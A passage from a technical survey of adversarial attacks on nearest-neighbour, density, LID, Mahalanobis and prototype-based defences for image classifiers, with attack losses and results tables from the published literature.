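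An attack that keeps η at 1 solves a different problem, because it tries to get two votes for class B by bringing the input within 1 of both 3 and 4. The input first meets this condition at 3, so the attack finds a change of 3 when a change of 2 would have been enough, and it overstates the classifier's robustness by 50%.

The fixed radius fails because stored examples are sparse in the gap between the classes, so the neighbourhood widens as the input enters the gap. When the input is at 2, its third-nearest point is 2 away, so a radius η recomputed there would already include the points at 3 and 4. Testing the label throughout the attack would also have revealed the flip, but the 2019 attack tested it only at steps 320, 360 and 400 of 400 to save time.

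### The improved attack

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU, the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The new loss is

Σ over i of max{ w_i · (‖x_i − x′‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 } + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

The first part falls to zero for a guide sample of the wrong class once it is inside the radius, and for one of the right class once it is outside. The small constant Δ prevents ties like the one at exactly 2 in the example. The second part penalises large changes, and a binary search finds a suitable c. A sigmoid is almost flat for distant guide samples and can cause numerical overflow with Euclidean distances, whereas the ReLU still provides a gradient for distant samples and avoids the overflow.

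The attack now recomputes the radius and the guide samples every few steps (every 20 in the tests on plain kNN). Half of the guide samples come from the image's own class, so the attack pushes the image away from that class while pulling it towards another. It also checks the predicted label regularly and saves the smallest successful change.

The 2020 attack also improves the search by repeating it from several of the nearest training examples that the defence assigns to other classes. A search that begins at the original image can get stuck before it reaches the border, because the neural network makes the loss surface uneven. The training examples already fool the defence, so the search only has to shrink the difference from the original image.

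For plain kNN with k = 1, an exact attack can find the smallest adversarial perturbation by solving a separate optimisation for the region around each stored example, which gives a true value to compare other attacks against. On a reduced MNIST task, 3s against 5s with 1,000 training images of each, the true mean perturbation size was 2.475. The 2019 attack's mean was 3.434, which is 39% too large, and the 2020 attack's was 2.748, 11% too large. The exact attack took about 30 hours, while the 2020 attack took five minutes. With k = 5, where the exact attack is impractical, the mean was 3.976 for the 2019 attack and 3.091 for the 2020 attack.

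### Results on four designs

Sitawarin and Wagner then ran both of their attacks on plain kNN and three defences that combine it with a neural network. They built each of the three twice, once on an ordinary MNIST network and once on the same network with l2 adversarial training. The table gives the mean l2 size of the smallest changes each attack found, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the two networks without a neighbour vote.

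| Model | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | – | – | 1.3970 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | – | – | 2.8263 |
| Plain kNN, k = 5 | 96.71% | 3.3185 | 2.1869 | – |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, ordinary | 98.77% | 1.9933 | 1.7539 | – |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, adversarially trained | 97.73% | 2.6792 | 2.4632 | – |
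| Vote at one layer, ordinary | 99.10% | 2.0964 | 1.5184 | – |
| Vote at one layer, adversarially trained | 98.71% | 2.9345 | 2.2992 | – |
| Dubey and colleagues, ordinary | 98.38% | 2.0057 | 1.2606 | – |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained | 96.80% | 2.6985 | 2.3979 | – |

Plain kNN and the adversarially trained single-layer vote seemed more robust than the adversarially trained network alone under the 2019 attack, but under the better 2020 attack both fell well below it, as did every other design. The defence of Dubey and colleagues, built on an ordinary network, did worse than that network with no defence, at 1.2606 compared with 1.3970.

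Adding a neighbour vote to an ordinary network still somewhat increased the change needed to fool it, except in the Dubey design. Adding a single-layer vote to the adversarially trained network raised clean accuracy from 96.47% to 98.71%, but reduced the mean change needed to fool it from 2.8263 to 2.2992. As in the 2019 tests, the two networks without the vote faced a different attack, which may account for some of the smaller differences.

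Sitawarin and Wagner tested each defence on only 100 MNIST test images that it had classified correctly before the attack, and they measured only l2 changes. Their version of the Dubey defence searched the MNIST training set, using features reduced to 64 dimensions and equal weights for all neighbours. They did not test the original ImageNet system, which has a far larger database, and said they could not conclude that it would necessarily fail. The 2020 attack also probably missed the true minimum on these networks, since it was 11% off on the much simpler problem where the minimum was known.

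Credibility held up better in this study than in 2019. The attack normally stops as soon as the label changes, when credibility is very low. Sitawarin and Wagner changed the stopping rule so that the attack accepted an image only if all or nearly all of its neighbours came from the target class. The mean change rose from 1.7539 to 3.3920 when they required a credibility of at least 0.275 (about 98% of the neighbours), and to 4.0323 when they required a credibility of 1 (all of them). Changes of this size were clearly visible and gave the digit features of the target class.

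They concluded that credibility might be a good filter for l2 attacks on MNIST, though a better attack could prove them wrong. They had changed only the attack's stopping condition, and its loss was still not designed to produce high credibility. A credibility threshold of 0.275 could also reject up to about a quarter of genuine images.

### A defence its own designers withdrew

Sitawarin and Wagner designed the single-layer vote in the table themselves. In 2019, they reported that it beat the best existing defences by a wide margin. After the 2020 attack, they marked its code as deprecated and described the reported results as inaccurate. They concluded that the method offers no significant improvement over adversarial training, except perhaps in clean accuracy.

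The attack behind the original figures was weaker than even the first sigmoid attack. Sitawarin and Wagner had removed the threshold function because they saw no noticeable difference without it. This left the attack minimising the sum of squared feature distances to the guide samples, which is equivalent to minimising the squared distance to their average, since the two differ only by a constant factor and a constant term. The attack had thus become a mean attack again, carried out in feature space on a nearby group of examples, although an input can win the vote without reaching the middle of such a group.

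The 2019 results did not show how much this inflated the figures. The attack succeeded on almost every image, so there was no obvious sign of failure, but the adversarial examples it found were further from the originals than necessary. The 2020 paper tests only MNIST, so it gives no corrected figure for CIFAR-10.

### Training a network to imitate the vote

Li and colleagues trained a single-layer network on top of the defence's features to predict how the k neighbours would vote, without choosing a target class or a radius. This network has gradients, so an attacker can run any standard attack on it and then submit the result to the real defence.

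The imitation has to learn more than the winning label. Votes of 75 to 0 and 40 to 35 produce the same label, but the second is much closer to flipping and contributes less to a total taken over several layers. Li and colleagues therefore trained the imitation mainly to match the full distribution of neighbour labels, by minimising

Σ over x of p(x) · (log p(x) − log q(x))

where p is the true share of neighbours in each class and q is the imitation's prediction. A smaller term rewards getting the winning label right.

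The table gives the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors under the oblivious attacks and the same attacks run through the imitation. FashionMNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Dataset | FGSM, oblivious | FGSM, imitation | BIM, oblivious | BIM, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.90% | 28.08% | 16.80% | 5.97% |
| SVHN | 28.60% | 19.94% | 17.90% | 10.23% |
| FashionMNIST | 31.65% | 24.65% | 16.28% | 12.88% |

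The results were less consistent against a kNN vote at one layer. The imitation helped the attack on MNIST and SVHN, but on FashionMNIST it made BIM slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 7.54% compared with 5.82% for the oblivious version.

Li and colleagues compared their best MNIST result, given there as 5.71%, with the 2019 sigmoid attack's 17.44%. Their mean l2 change was also smaller, at 1.49 compared with 3.48. However, the two attacks may have had different pixel limits. Li and colleagues used Papernot and McDaniel's settings, which allowed 0.25 on MNIST, while the sigmoid attack's limit was 0.2.

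Their credibility results cast some doubt on Sitawarin and Wagner's later, more hopeful finding. Their adversarial examples had an average credibility of 0.461 with a mean l2 change of 3.005. In another of their tests, a credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the adversarial examples but also rejected 48% of clean images.

### A softer vote and training against it

The attacks described so far mostly faced networks trained on simple images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, turned to CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and attacked Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on networks that already had adversarial training. Their loss, the adversarial soft kNN loss, treats the neighbour vote much like the output of an ordinary classifier. For each class c, it takes the K stored examples of that class closest to the original image and computes

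S_c = exp(average similarity between x′ and those K examples, divided by τ)

where τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss for an image whose true class is y is then

L = −log( S_y / Σ over all classes c of S_c )

The attacker changes the image to increase the loss L. This lowers the image's similarity to nearby examples of the right class relative to its similarity to all the other classes, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target class in advance. When the defence votes at several layers, the attack uses a weighted sum of the losses from each layer.

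The table gives accuracy under attack at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, with k = 5. The rows show whether the defence applied the nearest-neighbour vote at the network's third block of layers, its fourth, or both.

| Dataset | Vote held in | 2019 sigmoid attack | AdvKNN | ASK attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | third block | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | fourth block | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
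| CIFAR-10 | both | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |
| Imagenette | third block | 51.4% | 58.8% | 34.4% |
| Imagenette | fourth block | 56.5% | 44.9% | 26.7% |
| Imagenette | both | 58.4% | 50.5% | 34.5% |

The ASK attack won every comparison by at least 13 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues left out the strongest earlier attack, the 2020 version of Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, which recomputes the radius and guide samples. They used the 2019 version instead. They also gave every attack 20 steps, while the 2019 attack had originally used 400, so the older attacks might have done better with more steps.

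Some of their other tests measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing every detail of the defence. When the defence voted in the fourth block, accuracy was 55.2% under an attack on only the third block, 36.7% under an attack on the fourth, and 37.1% under an attack on both. An attacker who is unsure where the vote takes place can therefore target several layers with little loss of effectiveness. Guessing k wrongly mattered less. With a true k of 75, accuracy was 46.8% when the attacker assumed 15 and 40.8% when the attacker assumed the correct value. Keeping either setting secret would thus offer little protection.

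The attack tended to fail on images that lay deep inside their class. Before the attack, all 50 nearest neighbours were in the right class for 87% of the images on which it failed, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded.

Wang and colleagues also used their soft kNN loss for defence. During adversarial training, they generated a second set of adversarial examples that maximised this loss, and trained the network to reduce the loss on those as well. On CIFAR-10, with the vote in the fourth block, accuracy under the ASK attack rose from 36.7% with ordinary adversarial training to 43.6%. On Imagenette it rose from 26.7% to 30.6%. When both blocks voted, accuracy rose by only 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on Imagenette. The accuracy of the network's ordinary output under projected gradient descent also rose, from 31.65% to 40.36% on CIFAR-10.

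Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps reduced the trained defence's accuracy only from 43.6% to 42.9%, so the attack had largely converged. The attack could still have been weak because of a poor choice of loss, and the defence had trained against the same loss that the test used. The baseline was also modest. Wang and colleagues had trained it on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 4 intensity levels and tested it with changes of up to 8. Even their improved figure is slightly below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for adversarial training alone, though with a different network and different attacks.

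### Modern pretrained features

A developer today might build a neighbour vote on features from a large pretrained vision model without training a network. Direct tests of such a vote are scarce, but attacks on the features suggest how it would perform. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked DINOv2, a family of models that learned general image features without labels. Their attack uses the model's weights but no information about the system that uses the features. It alters an image over 50 gradient steps to make its features as dissimilar as possible from those of the original, after subtracting the average feature vector from both.

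The most relevant test for a neighbour vote is image retrieval, in which a system ranks stored images by their similarity to a query. On the easy queries in a set of Oxford building photographs, a typical pixel change of about 2.5 on the 255-step scale cut the smallest DINOv2 model's retrieval score from 82.1 to 0.6 out of 100, and the largest model's from 85.2 to 7.4. A vote among the retrieved images would have had almost no correct matches to count.

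Pulfer and colleagues used linear classifiers rather than neighbour votes in their classification tests, so they did not measure how often a vote would give the wrong label. Their attack also pushes an image's features away from those of the original without steering them towards another class. The altered image might end up far from all stored examples, where a distance check could reject it.

Changing the model's weights helped only when the change was thorough. Adversarial images made with the public DINOv2 weights reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on Imagenette to 0.2%. On the same images, accuracy was 10.4% after a light adjustment and 92.4% after full retraining for the task. Full retraining protects against an attacker who has only the public model, but an attacker with the retrained weights could run the attack again on them.

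Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, did include kNN classifiers, but they aimed to make images look unrelated to the task rather than to obtain a wrong label. They created altered images using two models from the CLIP family, which learn from images paired with text, and tested them on DINOv2 and SWAG. With both kNN and linear classifiers, the altered images became almost indistinguishable from images unrelated to the task. A defence that rejects unfamiliar inputs would then reject legitimate pictures, which can make a service unusable but does not get a wrong label past the vote. An attacker who wants a wrong label could apply the losses of Sitawarin and Wagner or of Wang and colleagues to these models, since both losses need only the gradients of the features and a set of stored examples to aim at.

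## Attacks on detectors that measure distance or density in feature space

An attacker defeats a neighbour vote by changing the votes, whereas a distance or density detector only scores how typical an input's features are. Common scores include kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance.

### Three scores

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed kernel density. Their detector looks at the class t that the classifier assigns to x and measures how crowded that class's training images are around x:

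K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ over s in X_t of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

X_t is the set of training images with label t, φ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to K(x) fades with distance. The detector rejects x if K(x) is below a threshold. Combining K(x) with a measure of the network's uncertainty gave an AUC of 90% or more in some tests.

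Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread over a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours, and for points filling a solid it takes in eight times as many. The exponent, 2 or 3, is the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated it from the distances r_1(x) to r_k(x) between an image and its k nearest neighbours:

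LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ over i from 1 to k of log( r_i(x) / r_k(x) ) ]^(−1)

If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is about 1.7. If they lie at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is about 26. A high value therefore means that the neighbours are all about equally far away. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high LID because genuine images occupy a low-dimensional part of the space, while an attack can change an image in any direction and usually moves it slightly outside that part. They also constructed an example in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same kernel density and the same mean distance to their neighbours, but LID values of 1.53 and 4.36 respectively.

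The detector calculates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer of the network, drawing neighbours from a random batch of 100 training images. A logistic regression then learns to separate adversarial images from clean and randomly noisy ones.

The Mahalanobis detector keeps no individual images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarised each class c by its mean feature vector μ_c, and all classes together by one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those means. The score is

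M(x) = max over c of [ −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) ]

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, with the distance in each direction divided by the standard deviation in that direction. A deviation of 2 in a direction with standard deviation 1 counts as much as a deviation of 20 in a direction with standard deviation 10. The classes share one covariance matrix because a single class typically has too few examples to estimate its own reliably, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains.

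### Adding density to the attack

Carlini and Wagner first tested the kernel density detector with an oblivious attack. The detector caught the adversarial examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of them had a higher density than the original image, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 could ignore the detector.

This is hard to reconcile with a later measurement by Ma and colleagues, who found an AUC of 91.35% for kernel density on CIFAR-10 against the same type of attack. Their network was different, with a clean accuracy of 84.56% compared with 91.5% for the earlier one. They also trained a logistic regression on the density, which could have learned to flag unusually high values instead of low ones. Either difference might explain the gap, but neither paper tests this.

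On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner had to take the detector into account. They added a penalty for low density to their usual objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max{ −log K(x′) − m, 0 } )

Here ℓ is low when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty disappears once the altered image lies in a denser region than half of the training images do, so the attack does not optimise for density beyond that point. The attack ran in two phases. The first found an image that fooled the classifier alone, and the second started from that image and optimised the full objective. This allowed a different constant c in each phase.

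The attack produced MNIST images that the detector accepted, but it needed a mean l2 change of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. People begin to notice changes of that size. Carlini and Wagner suggested that the detector works on MNIST because it is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on network features, and a closely related classifier had already proved hard to fool on that dataset.

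Keeping the training images secret did not stop the attack. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated density from 100 random training images. They also tried giving the defender 95% of the training data and the attacker the other 5%, and the attack still succeeded with the same mean change. A small independent sample is enough to reproduce the density estimate because the estimate describes the broad shape of a class.

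### How the LID detector seemed to resist attack

Ma and colleagues reported that local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detected Carlini–Wagner (CW) attacks with AUCs of 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN when the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Kernel density combined with network uncertainty scored 95.35%, 93.77% and 90.66%. LID was weaker against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, at 82.38%, but still better than the alternatives.

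Ma and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack on 1,000 images. It followed Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density, but penalised high LID at the layer just before the output probabilities. Against a detector that used only this layer, the attack failed for 100% of images on MNIST, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN. Against the full detector, it failed every time on all three datasets, although its objective covered only one of the layers that the detector used. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the objective does not make detection harder. They also wrote that their main aim was to characterise adversarial examples, and that LID was not meant as a pure defence.

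The failure rates should have been a warning that the attack's search was faulty. The CW attack has no limit on the size of the change, so it could in principle turn the image into a genuine picture of another class, which the classifier would label as that class and the detector would normally accept. Such images certainly exist, so a working search should not fail to find one almost every time.

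In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the gradient of the LID term. Software can compute this gradient as long as the same k images remain the nearest neighbours, but it only describes how to change the distances to those neighbours. To look typical, the altered image may need an entirely different set of neighbours, such as images deep inside the wrong class, and these don't affect the gradient until they are among the k nearest. The attack therefore stalled, and its images either were still classified correctly or still triggered the detector.

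This is gradient masking, which was common at the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients being missing, wrong, random or numerically unusable. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. LID was among the seven, although its designers had not proposed it as a defence.

They also listed symptoms for evaluators to look for. An attack with no size limit should succeed every time, and a larger limit should make attacks more successful. Attacks that take many gradient steps should beat those that take one. An attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who cannot, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. The LID result failed the first of these checks. The single-layer vote of Sitawarin and Wagner showed another symptom on MNIST, where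 an attack that used only predicted labels beat their gradient attack.

### High-confidence examples

Athalye and colleagues did not repair the LID gradient, because they found that they could do without it. The CW attack has a setting κ that controls how far past the class border it pushes an image. In its loss,

ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z_i is the network's raw output for class i, and t is the target class. With κ = 0, the attack stops pushing the image towards class t as soon as that class has the highest output. With κ = 20, it continues until class t leads every other class by 20. Ma and colleagues used the default settings, which produce images just past the decision boundary, where an image is likely to have neighbours from several classes and a high LID.

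Athalye and colleagues made high-confidence adversarial images for CIFAR-10 by attacking only the classifier, changing each colour value by at most 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 4/255. Classification accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of clean test images. The paper's summary table gives a slightly inconsistent accuracy of 5% at twice that limit, but both figures are close to zero.

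This oblivious attack did far better than the detector's designers had done with full knowledge, so more knowledge does not by itself make an attack stronger.

A defender might respond by training the detector on high-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tried this with the CW attack and EAD, which favours small l1 changes. They trained a separate LID detector for each attack and each value of κ, then tested it on images made with the same settings, which gives the defender an advantage. They also trained one detector per attack on all five values of κ. The table gives the share of CW examples detected on CIFAR-10, with the AUC in brackets.

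| κ | Trained on the same κ | Trained on all five values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.17% (99.05%) | 44.58% (84.18%) |
| 10 | 65.35% (93.87%) | 43.05% (83.18%) |
| 20 | 43.18% (83.24%) | 42.67% (82.24%) |
| 30 | 43.31% (82.87%) | 43.69% (82.00%) |
| 40 | 40.38% (82.87%) | 41.65% (82.09%) |

Even a detector trained for the matching confidence level missed more than half of the examples once κ reached 20. Training on a mixture of confidence levels did not fix this and removed most of the original success at κ = 0. One likely reason is that low-confidence examples have unusually high LID while high-confidence ones look much like clean images, so no single boundary separates both from clean images. EAD was harder to detect even at κ = 0, where one version reduced the detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 42.92%. Lu and colleagues do not report the false positive rates for these detection rates, so the AUCs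 are safer to compare.

They also made adversarial examples on a different network and passed them to the defended one. On MNIST with κ = 40, the detector caught about 31% of the EAD images and the classifier labelled fewer than 2% correctly, so roughly two-thirds of the images got past both. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 23%, but this is weaker evidence about the defence, because the classifier still labelled 69% of the transferred images correctly on its own.

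In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues later derived lower and upper bounds on the LID of an altered point. The bounds depend on the distances between the altered point, the original point and one unaltered reference point, and on the distribution of distances from the altered point to the rest of the data. The bounds, particularly the lower one, tend to rise with the size of the change. They took this as the missing theoretical justification for using LID to detect adversarial changes.

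The analysis explains why a point pushed away from the data tends to have a high LID, but it does not cover an attacker who chooses where the point ends up. The bounds depend on the distribution of distances from b, which changes when b moves into another class. The high-confidence CIFAR-10 images are a counterexample to any general rule that larger changes are easier to detect. They had moved further past the decision boundary than the images on which the detector worked, and the detector accepted nearly all of them.

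### Distance to class means

Lee and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis detector with LID. With thresholds that accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis detector caught 95.8% of CW examples on a ResNet, while LID caught 82.9%. They used logistic regression to weight and combine scores from several layers, and found that a detector tuned only on fast gradient sign examples could also detect more complex attacks. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

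One step in the design shows how exposed the score is. Before scoring an image, the detector changes it slightly in the direction that raises its own score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇M(x))

Lee and colleagues found that shifting each input slightly in the direction that raises its Mahalanobis score, M(x), better separates typical from unusual inputs. But an attacker needs the same gradient, ∇M(x), to make an adversarial image look typical. Unlike LID, the score depends on a fixed set of class means, so changes in the set of neighbours do not disrupt its gradient.

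*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) used this gradient in an attack that reverses the usual definition, in which a small change makes the model wrong. The attack changes an image by at least a stated amount while keeping the model's original, correct label, so the model confidently labels an image that people no longer recognise. In a pilot, five participants recognised about 9% of CIFAR-10 images after an l2 change of 12, while a ResNet-18 still labelled all of them correctly.

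With a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, a Mahalanobis detector flagged every one of these images. It also flagged 98% of ordinary adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent, so it worked well against oblivious attacks of both kinds. Borji then added the detector's distance d to the attack:

minimise L(x′, y) + λ · d(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ a fixed lower limit

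L is the classifier's loss on the correct label y, and λ is the weight of the penalty. He tested the results on the detector used in the attack and on a second fitted to separate data.

| λ | Label kept | Flagged by the attacked detector | Flagged by the separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |

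A penalty weight of λ = 0.001 was enough to reduce detection from 100% to 0%, and the attack still kept the label for at least 99% of images up to λ = 0.02. Above that, the penalty began to outweigh the aim of keeping the label. The size of the change stayed at about 12 throughout. The attack worked equally well on a detector it had not used, so the attacker needed the network's weights but not the detector's exact parameters. The same penalty also defeated the detector on an adversarially trained network.

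It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary adversarial examples. Borji's attacker wants the correct label, so moving the features back towards the correct class helps both to get that label and to evade the detector. An ordinary attacker has to move the features to another class, and the usual l2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, far smaller than a change of 12. The feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues suggest that an attacker can often do this on large images, though they were not tested against a Mahalanobis detector.

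Borji also compared several detectors, setting each one's threshold on clean images not used to fit that detector. The table shows the share of images each detector flagged.

| Images | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Same layer, separate covariance per class | Mahalanobis, earlier layer | Cosine kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Altered, no penalty | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
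| Altered, penalty for the last hidden layer | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Altered, penalty for both layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cosine kNN detector scores an image by the angle between its features and those of its nearest training images. It flagged none of the altered images, even when the attack did not try to evade detection, because their features still pointed in nearly the same direction as genuine ones. The angle does not depend on a feature vector's length. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it also gives no extra weight to directions in which genuine features barely vary. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also finds neighbours by cosine similarity, so it may share this weakness, although Borji did not test it.

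The detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class at first looked like an exception only because its threshold came from the same images that Borji had used to fit the matrices. It flagged every altered image at every value of λ, but it also flagged 77% of new clean images instead of the intended 5%. A matrix fitted to one class's images can match them so closely that new genuine images look distant by comparison. Setting the threshold on separate data removed the apparent robustness.

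How well the detectors worked also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the Mahalanobis detector caught at most half of the altered images even when the attack was not designed to evade it. Adding the small penalty to the attack again reduced detection to almost zero.

### When fooling the classifier and the detector conflict

An attacker with a usable gradient for the detector must still fool both the classifier and the detector, usually by minimising a weighted sum, L(x′) + λ · g(x′), where L is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants and g is low when the detector accepts the image. The right λ is unknown in advance and may change during the search. If λ is too high, the detector accepts the image but the classifier still labels it correctly, and if λ is too low, the classifier confidently mislabels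 the image but the detector rejects it. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack has used its limited budget on a condition it had already met.

Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector that runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much its predictions vary. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with a single combined objective, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The variation score is calculated from the network's probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude, so the search could not find a constant that balanced the objective's terms. Carlini and Wagner had to abandon the single objective to make progress.

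Bryniarski and colleagues propose two alternatives to the weighted sum. One is selective gradient descent, in which each step aims to reduce L if the classifier does not yet give the target label, and g otherwise. This needs no λ and never uses a step on a condition that the image already meets.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, however, so each step can undo the previous one. Orthogonal projected gradient descent therefore removes the part of a step that would affect the other condition. While the label is still wrong for the attacker, it replaces the gradient of L with

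∇L − ( (∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖² ) · ∇g

and, once the label is right for the attacker, it does the same with L and g exchanged.

Suppose an image has only two pixels. The direction that best fools the classifier is (1, 0), and the direction that best evades the detector is (−0.8, 0.6). A unit step along (1, 0) moves the image 0.8 in the wrong direction for the detector. Removing the component along the detector's direction leaves (0.36, 0.48). This step makes progress of 0.36 instead of 1 towards fooling the classifier but, if it is small, leaves the detector's score unchanged, so the attack doesn't undo its earlier progress against the detector.

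Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors, giving the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and detector. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier assigned the attacker's target, a randomly chosen wrong label, and the detector accepted the image. They set each detector's false positive rate at 5%. The table gives success rates at an l-infinity perturbation limit of 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, next to those of the best attack in each detector's original evaluation.

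| Detector | Dataset | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | – | 98.8% |

At the more usual perturbation limit of about 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded 100% of the time against all four detectors. At the same limit, it still succeeded 62% to 98% of the time when the threshold was so strict that each detector rejected half of all clean images.

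None of the four detectors uses kernel density, LID or Mahalanobis distance. The closest is the honeypot detector, whose designers train deliberate weaknesses into the network that attacks will tend to find. It stores the typical activations that each weakness produces and rejects inputs whose activations have too high a cosine similarity to them. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the first one's activations, the sensitivity detector compares the predictions of two related networks, and the steganalysis detector uses statistics of neighbouring pixels. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the steganalysis detector with a small neural network in place of its original classifier, so their result applies less directly to the published version.

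The orthogonal attack was also much weaker than the selective one on Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller limit, so neither method is a safe default. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the attack without adapting it to the defence. It resolves a conflict between two useful gradients but cannot create a useful gradient where none exists. An attacker optimising against LID would still need a surrogate loss that moves the image towards a new set of neighbours.

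A defender can also use such attacks in training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier. Gradient attacks alter images to raise the detector's loss, and training adjusts the detector's parameters to lower it. Tramèr's test applies to such detectors too, so evaluators would need to try a stronger attack before believing a very high score.

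## Attacks on classifiers with learned prototypes

Unlike distance and density detectors, which use a network's existing features, a classifier with learned prototypes shapes the features during training so that images of each class cluster around a common point, far from the other classes. Several research groups hoped that this separation would prevent small pixel changes from moving an image's features from one class to another, and some claimed robustness without adversarial training.

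### Pulling a class together and pushing classes apart

The training loss usually has three parts. One rewards the correct label, one pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its class, and one pushes the prototypes away from each other. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, write the first two as

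−log p_y(x) + (λ/2) · ‖φ(x) − c_y‖²

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the true class y, c_y is that class's prototype, and λ sets the strength of the pull. For the push, they find each prototype's nearest rival and reward the distance between the two. They measure that distance by adding up the square roots of the differences in each coordinate. A square root rises most steeply near zero, so the push is strongest between prototypes that are close together. They also keep all prototypes at the same distance from the origin, because training could otherwise lower the loss just by moving everything outwards.

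A wide gap between prototypes protects an image against small changes to its features. Suppose an image's features lie 1 unit from the prototype of the correct class and 9 units from the nearest prototype of another class. Moving the features by 1 unit brings them at most 1 unit closer to the wrong prototype and takes them at most 1 unit further from the correct one, so they have to move at least (9 − 1)/2 = 4 units before the label changes.

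But the attacker changes pixels, and the network determines how far the features move in response. If the network never moves the features more than L times as far as the image moved, a feature margin of ε protects against pixel changes of up to ε/L (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*). In the example, the feature margin of 4 would guarantee an input margin of 2 if L were 2, but only 0.04 if L were 100.

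Separation alone therefore does not measure robustness. Multiplying every feature and every prototype by 10 makes the gaps ten times wider, but it also makes L ten times larger and leaves every decision unchanged. Normalising the prototypes rules out this rescaling, but the network's features can still change sharply with small changes to the input between the classes, and training on clean images does little to prevent this.

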